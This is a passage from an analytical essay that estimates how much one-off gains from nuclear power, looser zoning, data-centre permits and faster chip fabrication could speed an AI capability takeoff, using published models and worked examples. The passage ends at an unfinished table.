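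None of these estimates depends on how badly run the rest of the world is. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, higher output pays for more chips and data, so a reform that made the world richer would add to AI's inputs. But acceleration depends on how strongly each quantity responds to the others, and a reform that doubles output once does not necessarily change any of those responses. In their model, as in the simple one, a fixed amount of slack cannot start an acceleration by itself.

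They do discuss one-off gains inside AI research, which they call growth spurts. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, an AI can at most double its speed, and progress from that source then ends. A spurt can also stall because AI improves only one part of a process. This waste is almost the reverse of closed borders, because the gain is small but AI can get it within days and use it immediately for more research.

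Davidson's model includes a larger one-off gain from raising the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. In 2023 he thought developers could raise that share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, though he expected only a factor of 10 to 100 to remain by 2030. He guessed that once investors saw what AI was worth, the share would triple each year until it reached a limit. A tenfold rise would take about two years and would cover a quarter of the distance from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. After that, in his words, raising the share "stops having an effect".

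In his simulations, takeoffs of less than a year mostly happen when the distance is short and developers still have enough of this slack to raise the share a lot. These results are the best support in a published model for the idea that unused resources can make takeoff sudden. But the unused resource here is computing power, and raising the share takes little more than money and a decision. The model has no comparable term for badly used land or overregulated industries, and it leaves out delays in putting AI to work, which matter a great deal for both.

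*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that once AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort could keep growing 25-fold a year, since the efficiency of running AI systems has been rising about tenfold a year and the computing power for running them about 2.5-fold. At that pace, a fourfold gain from slack equals about five months of ordinary progress. The essay concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in under a decade, though fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. It treats bureaucracy mainly as something that could stop governments from using AI well, and recommends clearing it away in advance.

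Inefficiency outside AI research matters more if the feedback loop runs through the physical economy. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes a loop through AI software from loops through chip design and chip production. Wasteful construction or a shortage of electricity would directly limit chip production, but would affect the software loop only indirectly, because better software needs no new factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models loops of both kinds, across several fields of research and through the wider economy. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields, and simulated growth still becomes infinite within six years. If that is right, a modest gain outside software could matter when it strengthens a loop, even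 though the same gain would soon be exhausted if it only raised output once.

### How much headroom is there?

The simple model sets no upper limit on AI capability, but real AI systems must have one. If the first AGI is already close to that limit, even a strong feedback loop won't make AI much more capable.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that machines have fairly little room to do better than the brain. He made this argument in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a LessWrong post, and used it against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Yudkowsky had long held that the brain is very far from the limits of physics, which would leave machines enormous room to improve on it.

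A quick calculation seems to support Yudkowsky. The brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure used earlier to estimate the number of AGI copies, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain appears to use nearly seven million times that much per operation.

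Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison. A connection between neurons does something closer to multiplying than to erasing a bit, and it must do so fairly reliably, which takes far more energy. Much of the brain's energy also goes to moving signals, as it does in a computer chip. After accounting for both, he finds the brain close to the best that any conventional computer could achieve with the same energy. He similarly argues that living cells are already near the limits for tiny machines. If so, an AGI could not achieve a thousandfold improvement in either computing or nanotechnology, and a sudden takeoff would be much less likely.

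Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), denied that Cannell had found a fundamental limit on the energy needed to send a signal along a wire. If Byrnes is right, computers could become considerably more efficient than the brain.

Others reply that energy efficiency matters little even if Cannell is right about it. A brain is limited to the energy its body can get from food, but a data centre's owners can buy as much power as they can afford. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's energy would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2 an hour, much less than a skilled worker's wage. The first AGI might also be far less efficient than a brain, which would leave it plenty of room to improve before it reached Cannell's ceiling.

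A brain can be efficient per operation and still use its operations poorly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Large numbers of AIs that only matched the best human researchers could transform research without breaking any limit that Cannell describes.

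These replies seem to refute the claim that efficient brains rule out a fast takeoff. Cannell's argument is still relevant to how much any one inefficiency could speed up takeoff. If he is right about computing, the feedback loop would reach its limits sooner, and one-off gains from elsewhere in the economy would make up a larger share of the remaining speed-up. Improvements in AI itself could exceed those gains by several orders of magnitude if his critics are right.

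## How much could nuclear power and looser zoning contribute, and how soon?

Nuclear power and zoning are on Zoellner's list of obvious inefficiencies. In both cases people know what to do but lack permission or money, or have to wait years for construction. Both matter for AI because a data centre needs electricity and a site.

### Reactor costs in four countries

Economists usually compare reactors by "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it overnight and so pay no interest. *Projected Costs of Generating Electricity* (2020), by the International Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency, gives the overnight costs that each country expected for new plants. The table lists them with approximate construction times.

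| Country | Expected cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $2,200 | About 5 years for many older plants, up to 10 for recent ones |
| China | $2,500 | Mostly 5 to 7 years |
| France | $4,000 | 17 years for Flamanville 3, its newest reactor |
| United States | $4,250 | About 10 years for each of the two new reactors at Vogtle, Georgia |

The American figure turned out to be far too low. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) put the total price of the Vogtle expansion at $25 billion, or about $11,000 per kilowatt, up from a first estimate of $14 billion. They expected it to rise further, and they also warned that hardly any independently verified cost data exist for China, Japan and South Korea, so the cost gap between East Asia and the West may be smaller than it looks. The difference in construction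 times is easier to check.

Researchers dispute whether reactors have to be expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, gathered the overnight costs of 349 reactors because earlier work had covered almost only the United States and France. Costs fell in South Korea, rose mildly in France and rose sharply in the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a summary by one of the three, says that all the evidence for dramatic increases comes from the United States, where about a third of the fleet was still under construction when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

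Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest and that Lovering and her co-authors had picked their data selectively, ignoring known problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest matters most for slow projects. At 7% a year, with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a five-year build and about 45% to that of a ten-year build.

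Overnight cost excludes interest, so it shows how much of the increase came from construction rather than financing. American reactors that were under construction in 1979 and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributes the extra cost to rework and redesign, as regulators applied new safety rules to half-built plants.

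If Lovering and her co-authors are right, better institutions could remove much of American reactor construction costs. The objections cast more doubt on their figures than on this conclusion, since their critics can accept that South Korea and China build faster.

### What went wrong on American sites

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the four standard reactor designs American utilities had built most often became more expensive as more plants were built, contrary to the common assumption that repetition lowers costs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Across the industry, cost more than doubled each time total American capacity doubled.

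The reactor in one common plant design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but the cost of building the plant rose. Indirect costs, such as engineering, purchasing, scheduling and supervision, made up 72% of the increase.

For the years up to 2017, they examined only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work, about 30% to research and redesign, and the rest to falling performance on site. The containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the first figure isn't the share of nuclear costs due to regulation, though people often quote it that way. Regulation probably also contributed to the redesign and the poor performance, so its share of the building's cost increase could be more than 30%.

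In interviews, skilled workers on nuclear projects said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of bad management: missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and crews from different trades needing the same space. At Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

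Much of the indirect cost of building a nuclear plant is cognitive work, and AI could plausibly redesign a support, reorder the deliveries and keep the crews out of one another's way. This supports the everything overhang more than if permits alone explained the high costs. But when Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled a containment building with automated equipment and better management on site, its cost fell by only 34%, leaving it 30% above the 1976 level, because the newer design's thicker walls still needed the steel and concrete.

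### Licensing, building and parts

New reactors take a long time to produce power mainly because of licensing, construction and the supply chain. At Vogtle, licensing took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, and construction took about ten more. Only a handful of forges in the world can make the pressure vessel of a large reactor, so a sudden wave of orders would create a queue.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been shortening the first of these. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules, and in November 2026 it published new deadlines for the hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of 18 months for the most complex cases, 12 for simpler ones and six for the simplest. Earlier hearings often took years. The new hearings will also start during the NRC staff's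 technical review instead of after it.

Another new rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have sponsored. In July the NRC also proposed a much larger, 553-page overhaul, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

The NRC still needs staff to apply faster rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. One commissioner told Congress that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". AI might make up for some of these losses, since reading long technical applications is the sort of work language models do well.

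But licensing is now the smaller part of the delay. If the NRC approves a reactor in 18 months and the owner builds it in six and a half years, which would be quick for America, first power comes after eight years. Abolishing licensing would cut that to six and a half. Regulation matters more if it also slows construction, as it did after Three Mile Island, and shorter hearings don't address that.

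Sustained building raised China's nuclear output from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, another edition of Pielke's article. That is equivalent to 56 gigawatts running all year, so China added a little under 2 gigawatts of steady output a year on average, though it builds faster now than it did at first. Building at that average pace would add about 5 gigawatts over a three-year takeoff, and only from reactors started years before.

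### Restarts and extra output

Companies can get nuclear power sooner by repairing old reactors. Three American plants that closed between 2019 and 2022 because their electricity cost too much are preparing to restart with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. According to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, their combined output is 2.25 gigawatts, and no commercial reactor is known to have restarted after its owner began decommissioning it. Two of the three plants have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for the power.

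| Plant | Output | Technology customer | Expected first power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | None | Around March 2027 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google | 2029 |

The outputs and dates come from Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* (2026). The headline is premature, since none of the three reactors had restarted when the article appeared.

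Palisades is the furthest along, and it has been slow. According to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*, a federal official suggested the restart to the plant's buyer, Holtec, in 2022. Holtec planned to generate power by October 2025, but inspectors then found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that fuel loading began in August 2026, but one fuel assembly tipped by 30 degrees and Holtec had to build a special canister to remove it. At the end of October, the energy secretary was predicting a restart before 2027. Holtec would not give a date, though it has a contract to sell power from 1 March.

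So restarting an existing plant, with eager officials and generous public money, will have taken almost five years. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, treats the three restarts as evidence that regulators can act quickly. That seems fair, but the cracked tubes and the tipped fuel assembly caused much of the delay at Palisades, and no mandate could have prevented those problems.

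Crane's owner, Constellation, started the project in 2024 and expects to spend $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, much less than for a new reactor. The plant still needed a federal decision before it could use the grid fully. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another of its plants, in Philadelphia.

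The quickest nuclear option is to get more power out of existing reactors through upgrades, called uprates. Constellation has signed 20-year agreements with Google and Amazon that support more than $7 billion of investment in about 1,080 megawatts of extra capacity. This isn't cheap, at roughly $6,500 per kilowatt, but The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026) reports that the first of the Google capacity should arrive in 2028, two years after the deal. New reactors will take longer. In 2024 Google agreed to buy power from small reactors by the start-up Kairos Power, which aimed to have the first running by 2030 and the rest by 2035.

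Nuclear power as a whole passes the feedback test, because its electricity can go straight to data centres, and it passes the size test over a few decades. It does less well on the second test, since AI could improve the engineering but not supply the licence or the forges. It fails on lead time unless takeoff is slow or someone started building plants long before it.

### A gigawatt in two years or eight

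AI developers can use gas turbines or solar farms instead of waiting for reactors. A company that already has gas turbines can install them within months, though makers of large turbines have years of orders to fill. Solar farms and batteries take a year or two to build. Because panels produce nothing at night, a data centre that uses 1 gigawatt around the clock would need roughly 4 gigawatts of panels in a sunny place, about 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and some gas for cloudy weeks. This takes a lot of land, but developers can use each part of the solar farm as they finish it.

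These alternatives limit how much an AI developer would gain from cheap, quick reactors, because removing an inefficiency helps only as much as the result improves on the next best option. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so a developer would rather have expensive power next year than cheap power in 2034.

The model from the previous section gives a rough idea of what the delay costs. Suppose that takeoff would last three years without any extra power, and that a developer orders one more gigawatt on the first day. Chips are ready and waiting, so computing power rises in proportion to electricity. As before, four times as much computing power makes research go twice as fast (λ = 0.5). If the developer starts with 5 gigawatts, the new one raises its computing power by a factor of 1.2 and the speed of research by √1.2, or about 1.095. When the gigawatt arrives after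 two years, takeoff lasts

2 + (3 − 2) ÷ 1.095 ≈ 2.91 years,

which is about a month less than three years. The table gives the time saved in this and other cases.

| New gigawatt arrives after | Developer has 1 GW | Developer has 5 GW | Developer has 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 11 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 years | 3.5 months | 1 month | 9 days |
| 8 years | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

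If takeoff lasts three years and construction starts when AGI arrives, a gigawatt of capacity that takes eight years to build will come online five years after takeoff ends. To have it ready as early as a gigawatt that takes two years to build, AI would have to cut the construction time by three quarters, or the owner would have to start building six years before AGI.

The assumption about chips is generous. If chips are the bottleneck, there are no extra chips for the new gigawatt to power, so it saves no time even if it arrives on the first day. If electricity is the bottleneck, the table is about right for one developer, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the value of λ.

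### Homes in productive cities

Zoning reduces output less visibly, by keeping workers out of cities where they would produce more. Workers produce more in these cities partly because the firms are better and people learn from one another. If the law stops builders from adding homes there, newcomers bid up rents and many other people stay away. Suppose a worker would produce $150,000 a year in San Francisco and $100,000 at home. A rule that keeps out a million such workers costs $50 billion a year, which is under 0.2% of American output. The loss becomes large only if many millions of people would move.

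The best-known estimate of how housing limits affect growth comes from Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti's *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019). They modelled 220 American metropolitan areas and concluded that these limits had lowered the country's growth between 1964 and 2009 by 36%. In their main scenario, New York, San Francisco and San Jose loosened their rules to match the median city, which they estimated would have raised output in 2009 by 3.7%.

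In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that those two results are inconsistent. Output in the model had grown by about 0.8% a year and would have grown by about 1.1% under looser rules. Over 45 years that difference compounds to about 14%, nearly four times the reported gain. In the version of the model where people move freely between cities, the gain should have been 36% instead of 8.9%. Hsieh and Moretti accepted the correction.

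This made the estimated gains larger, but another economist, Brian Greaney, later found more basic mistakes in the model, and correcting them made the gains far smaller. The version with free movement was hard to believe anyway, because in it New York grew to several times its actual size.

Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga used a different model in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (2023), in which bigger cities make people more productive but also bring longer commutes and more expensive homes, and residents restrict building to protect themselves from both. They estimated that looser rules in the most restrictive big cities would raise output per person by roughly 8% but consumption per person by only about 2%, because extra commuting and housing costs would absorb most of the gain.

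The 8% estimate seems the safest of these to use. It equals about two and a half years of growth at 3%, which is a good result for a change in the law but tiny compared with the estimated gains from open borders. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to matter for either kind of takeoff.

The gains from looser zoning would also come slowly. America builds about 1.4 million homes a year, so housing ten million extra households in productive cities would take all of the country's builders about seven years at the current rate. Robots might speed this up, but only once they exist in large numbers. Zoning also does badly on the second test, because the missing input is the consent of nearby residents.

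AGI would also make restrictive zoning matter less. Much of the gain from moving people to San Francisco comes from putting skilled workers near good firms, and an AI worker could join any firm over a network without needing housing nearby. As AI took over more cognitive work, housing limits would hold back a shrinking part of the economy, mainly jobs that someone must do in person. An AGI would therefore have little reason to fight over residential zoning.

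AI adds directly to housing demand because data centres need thousands of construction workers for a few years, often in small towns with few spare homes. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* that rents have risen by nearly 50% in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is building a huge campus for OpenAI.

### Permission for data centres

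Rules about where companies may build data centres and when they may connect them to the grid affect AI much more directly. Texas had long been one of the easiest places in America to get permission for both. By August 2026, developers were asking to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, to the state's main grid. Their requests totalled over 474 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was a little over 90.

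On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. The grid's operator, ERCOT, immediately paused its study of the first group of large projects and stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

The permits resumed on 16 November, and the first one apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* says that only the pause on permits had ended, and that as of 28 November nothing public showed that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Some reports nevertheless said the freeze was over. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners were to discuss them a week later.

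By then Abbott had lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers could write stricter rules. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* lists residents' objections, including noise, water use, higher electricity bills and sites close to their homes. Companies have done little to reassure them. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual energy and water figures, but only six had indicated by early December that they might agree, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports.

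The pause held back far less than the total in the queue, because developers often request connections in several places and build in only one. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totaling 302 gigawatts, from its first study and provisionally put 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. That 66 gigawatts is over a hundred times the 618 megawatts Oracle had delivered at Abilene by then, so the amount at stake is large even if only a small part of it is real.

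Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. Kern finds that most of the Texas projects going ahead have both a customer and their own power supply, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. Having their own supply protects these projects from a pause like ERCOT's but not from a pause on permits, since a gas plant also needs an air permit. It may also serve the state poorly in the long run, because each site has to build backup capacity that a grid could have shared.

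In the worked example, a four-month pause would delay the gigawatt's arrival from two years to two years and four months. A developer with 1 gigawatt would then save a little over two months instead of three and a half. A moratorium of a year or more would cancel the whole gain in a three-year takeoff.

Permission for data centres does better on the four tests than reactors or housing. The amounts are large, the power goes straight into AI, and a permit takes effect the day an official signs it, although building still takes a year or two. Permission is weakest on the second test, because AI can write the application and design a quieter cooling system, but the decision belongs to officials who answer to voters. This slack may also be gone by the time an AGI arrives. Abbott welcomed the industry until his state had hundreds of data centres, and the faster developers build, the more neighbours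 they have to persuade.

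## How much could faster chip fabrication contribute, and how soon?

Chips are a more direct input to AI than electricity or land. A new AI chip can train or run AI systems within weeks of reaching a data centre, so any gain in chip-making feeds back into AI progress almost at once. But making more chips takes a long time, which is a difficulty for the idea of an everything overhang.

### From design to data centre

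Several companies help make each AI chip. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A fab prints them onto a silicon disc, or wafer, using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory.

| Step | Main suppliers | Lead time |
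|---|---|---|
| Design | Many, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 2 to 3 years |
| Lithography machines | One for the most advanced type (ASML) | More than a year per machine |
| Wafer fabrication | Three for advanced chips (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | 2 to 3 years to build a fab, 1 to 2 more to reach full output |
| Memory | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | 4 to 5 years |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel and some contractors | About 2 years for a new plant |

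The times for wafer fabrication come from C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. SemiWiki quotes him as saying of Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories, that there are "no shortcuts". Wei has an interest in discouraging new rivals. Still, TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and, as Focus Taiwan reports, did not start commercial production there until the end of 2024.

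Many of these steps can overlap. A company can order machines while builders are pouring concrete, so adding capacity takes roughly as long as the slowest step, not all the steps combined. But a fab can't make chips without lithography machines, and a data centre can't use processors without memory.

Lithography has the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and fill 40 freight containers each. In July 2026 TSMC expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance, but by October tool supply was "tight", according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026).

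A new manufacturing process takes longer than a new fab. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said developing a process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. Copying an existing process is much quicker. In October TSMC announced another fab in Tainan for its established 3-nanometre process, where production is due to start in the first half of 2028.

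### How much of the delay is regulation?

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas.

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when the average was 642 in Taiwan and 675 in China. If American fabs had been built as quickly as Taiwan's that decade, they would have opened about nine months sooner on average. Regulation probably explains only part of that gap. The United States completed 22 new fabs in the 2010s, so its builders had less practice. TSMC's first Arizona fab opened about a year late, which the company blamed on a shortage of skilled workers.

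These averages exclude the time a company spends getting permits before construction starts. VerWey cites a White House report that found air-quality permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years across projects of all kinds, though in 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from them. State and local governments grant most environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of them, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*.

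Adding 18 months for permits to the nine-month gap gives a delay of at most about 27 months for an American fab that didn't need a full federal review. American regulation has much less effect on the world's supply, because TSMC is building 13 of its roughly 20 new plants in Taiwan. TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026) quotes Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, as saying that building memory capacity abroad takes the same time "regardless of location", which is some evidence that rules aren't the main obstacle elsewhere either. But he was defending a decision to build mainly in South Korea, and he added that existing infrastructure there allows a much faster response, which rather undercuts his first remark.

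Even if governments removed every unnecessary rule, a new fab would take about two years to build and at least another year to reach full output.

### Supply at the end of 2026

Chip makers are expanding much faster than they were when Zoellner made his list in 2024. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is putting up about 20 fab buildings at once, where it used to put up four or five. The company plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, nearly twice its average for the previous three years, and has promised a total of $265 billion for Arizona. It expects its yearly capacity for its newest chips, the 2-nanometre family, to more than double in 2027.

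The situation is worse for memory. In March 2026 Chey said that memory wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and would probably not catch up until around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). Makers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, which has made phones and computers more expensive. Samsung's next big memory plant and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are not due to start production until about 2028.

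SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, also expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030. In 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), he says he sees no sign of oversupply and that any future downturn would be gentle. His company benefits when customers believe this, since they then sign long contracts at high prices. But customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Investors are less sure than Kwak, and SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

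Packaging capacity is also short. t.media reports that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors to memory, is growing by about 80% a year and that the company is trying to triple its capacity. At that rate, demand would also triple in less than two years.

It is harder to tell whether chips or electricity limits new data centres. TSMC told an analyst in January 2026 that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A chip maker would naturally see it that way, and the queue for grid connections in Texas suggests that many developers are short of power.

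Both shortages can be real, because electricity is scarce in particular places while the chip shortage is worldwide. A developer that can't get power in Texas may find it in another state, but it has to get HBM from the same three companies wherever it builds. High memory prices and contracts for 2028 suggest that chips were the tighter limit worldwide at the end of 2026. That could change within a year or two if new fabs open faster than new power plants.

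### Was Zoellner's ranking right?

Zoellner ranked slow fab construction below nuclear power, genetic engineering and zoning. If the measure is economic output, he was right to rank it below zoning. TSMC's sales for 2026 should be about $176 billion, or roughly 0.15% of world output. For America alone, the 8% gain that Duranton and Puga estimated from looser zoning would be worth more than ten times TSMC's sales.

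The ranking is wrong for capability takeoff, where faster chip fabrication matters more than looser zoning or new reactors. More chips mean more AI, whereas looser zoning does almost nothing for AI research and new reactors arrive too late for most takeoffs.

Chips also do better on the test of whether AI can supply what is missing. The world clearly isn't building fabs as fast as it could. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, twice the minimum it planned to invest in capacity during the whole year. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that is from a one-off gain on its stake in another chip maker. TSMC is also cautious, because a fab that opens just as demand collapses loses a lot of money. Tom's Hardware reports that Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about investing so much.

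Doubt about future demand is part of what holds chip makers back. An AGI could remove that doubt just by existing. If it could do most skilled work, its owner could sign a ten-year contract for every chip a new fab could make, and the fab's builders could borrow against the contract. No voter or planning board would have to change their mind. Doubt about chip demand fits the everything overhang better than reactors or zoning do, except that a contract can't make the fab open sooner than is physically possible.

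TSMC has already taken up some of this slack by roughly doubling its investment without AGI, because weaker AI systems were useful enough to create the demand. This is what Zoellner hoped would happen in general, and it supports Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff. But TSMC's investment in 2026 is less than 1% of the $7 trillion in Altman's reported plan.

### What a better planner could speed up

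An AGI might get more chips from existing fabs. One way is to raise yield, the share of chips that work. If 80% of the chips on a wafer work, perfect yield would add 25%. Another is better scheduling. A wafer spends three months or more going through hundreds of steps, and much of that time it is waiting for a machine. If the scarcest type of machine is in use 90% of the time, perfect scheduling would add at most 11%. With these figures, the two improvements together could raise output by at most about 39%.

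The real figures are probably lower, because manufacturers have worked on both problems for decades. TSMC is already converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips and moving work between fabs to increase output. Its next process, A14, has a yield of almost 90% on a memory test circuit two years before full production, although large AI processors are harder to make without a flaw.

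Better chip design has more potential, because it gets more computing from each wafer without a new factory. After five to seven years of work, the A14 process will make chips only 10–15% faster than today's best process at the same power, or cut their power use by 25–30% at the same speed. A better arrangement of processor and memory could plausibly gain more. Better code can also get more out of existing chips. AI could shorten the two to three years a design now takes, since most of the work is done on computers. But the first wafers would still need several months in the fab, and engineers would have to test them before ordering more. Even if an AI finished a design overnight, the new chips would take perhaps a year to reach data centres in quantity.

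Production of lithography machines is harder to speed up. AI could improve the plans and find faults sooner, but people still have to polish the mirrors, assemble the parts and train more workers to do both. If ASML or one of its suppliers needs a larger factory, that has to be built first.

New processes take a long time to develop because engineers learn by making wafers and measuring them. If a process needs ten rounds of changes and each round takes four months, development takes more than three years, however quickly anyone analyses the results. A superintelligence might help most by improving simulations, which could reduce the number of rounds, but it couldn't get a wafer through the fab in a day. Manufacturers also have to show that chips will last. A standard test runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

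TSMC's plans for High-NA EUV, ASML's latest type of lithography machine, show how cautious chip manufacturers are. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC will start using it only in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough. An AGI might persuade TSMC to adopt the machines sooner, but until they worked reliably, TSMC would risk losing output that it could have had from the old ones.

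### Doubling output in four years instead of six

Suppose that AGI arrives when the world has as many AI chips as its fabs make in two years, and that chips neither improve nor wear out. Chip output would normally double every six years (12% growth a year). With the AGI's help, it doubles every four years (19% growth a year). The table gives the total stock of chips, measured in years of output at the starting rate. In the last column, faster growth begins only after three years, because the AGI has to wait for new fabs.

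| Years after AGI | Doubling every 6 years | Doubling every 4 years at once | Doubling every 4 years after a 3-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 17.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 20.8 | 28.9 | 24.9 |

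After one year the faster growth has added only 1% to the stock. After ten years it has added 39%, or 19% if new fabs take three years. The stock responds slowly because in the early years most chips come from machines already running when the AGI arrived.

We can convert this into time saved by assuming, as before, that quadrupling the number of chips doubles the speed of AI research, and that takeoff ends once AI has done a fixed amount of research. In a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted one year, the faster growth saves less than a day. In a ten-year takeoff, it saves about six months, or ten weeks with the three-year wait.

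The example leaves out a quicker way to get more AI chips, which is to stop making other chips. In the third quarter of 2026, phones accounted for 21% of TSMC's sales and high-performance computing, which includes AI, for 68%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If the AGI's owner bought all the phone capacity and used it for AI chips, output of those chips could rise by about 30%. Suppose the switch takes six months and growth is otherwise unchanged.

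| Change | Time saved in a 1-year takeoff | In a 3-year takeoff | In a 10-year takeoff |
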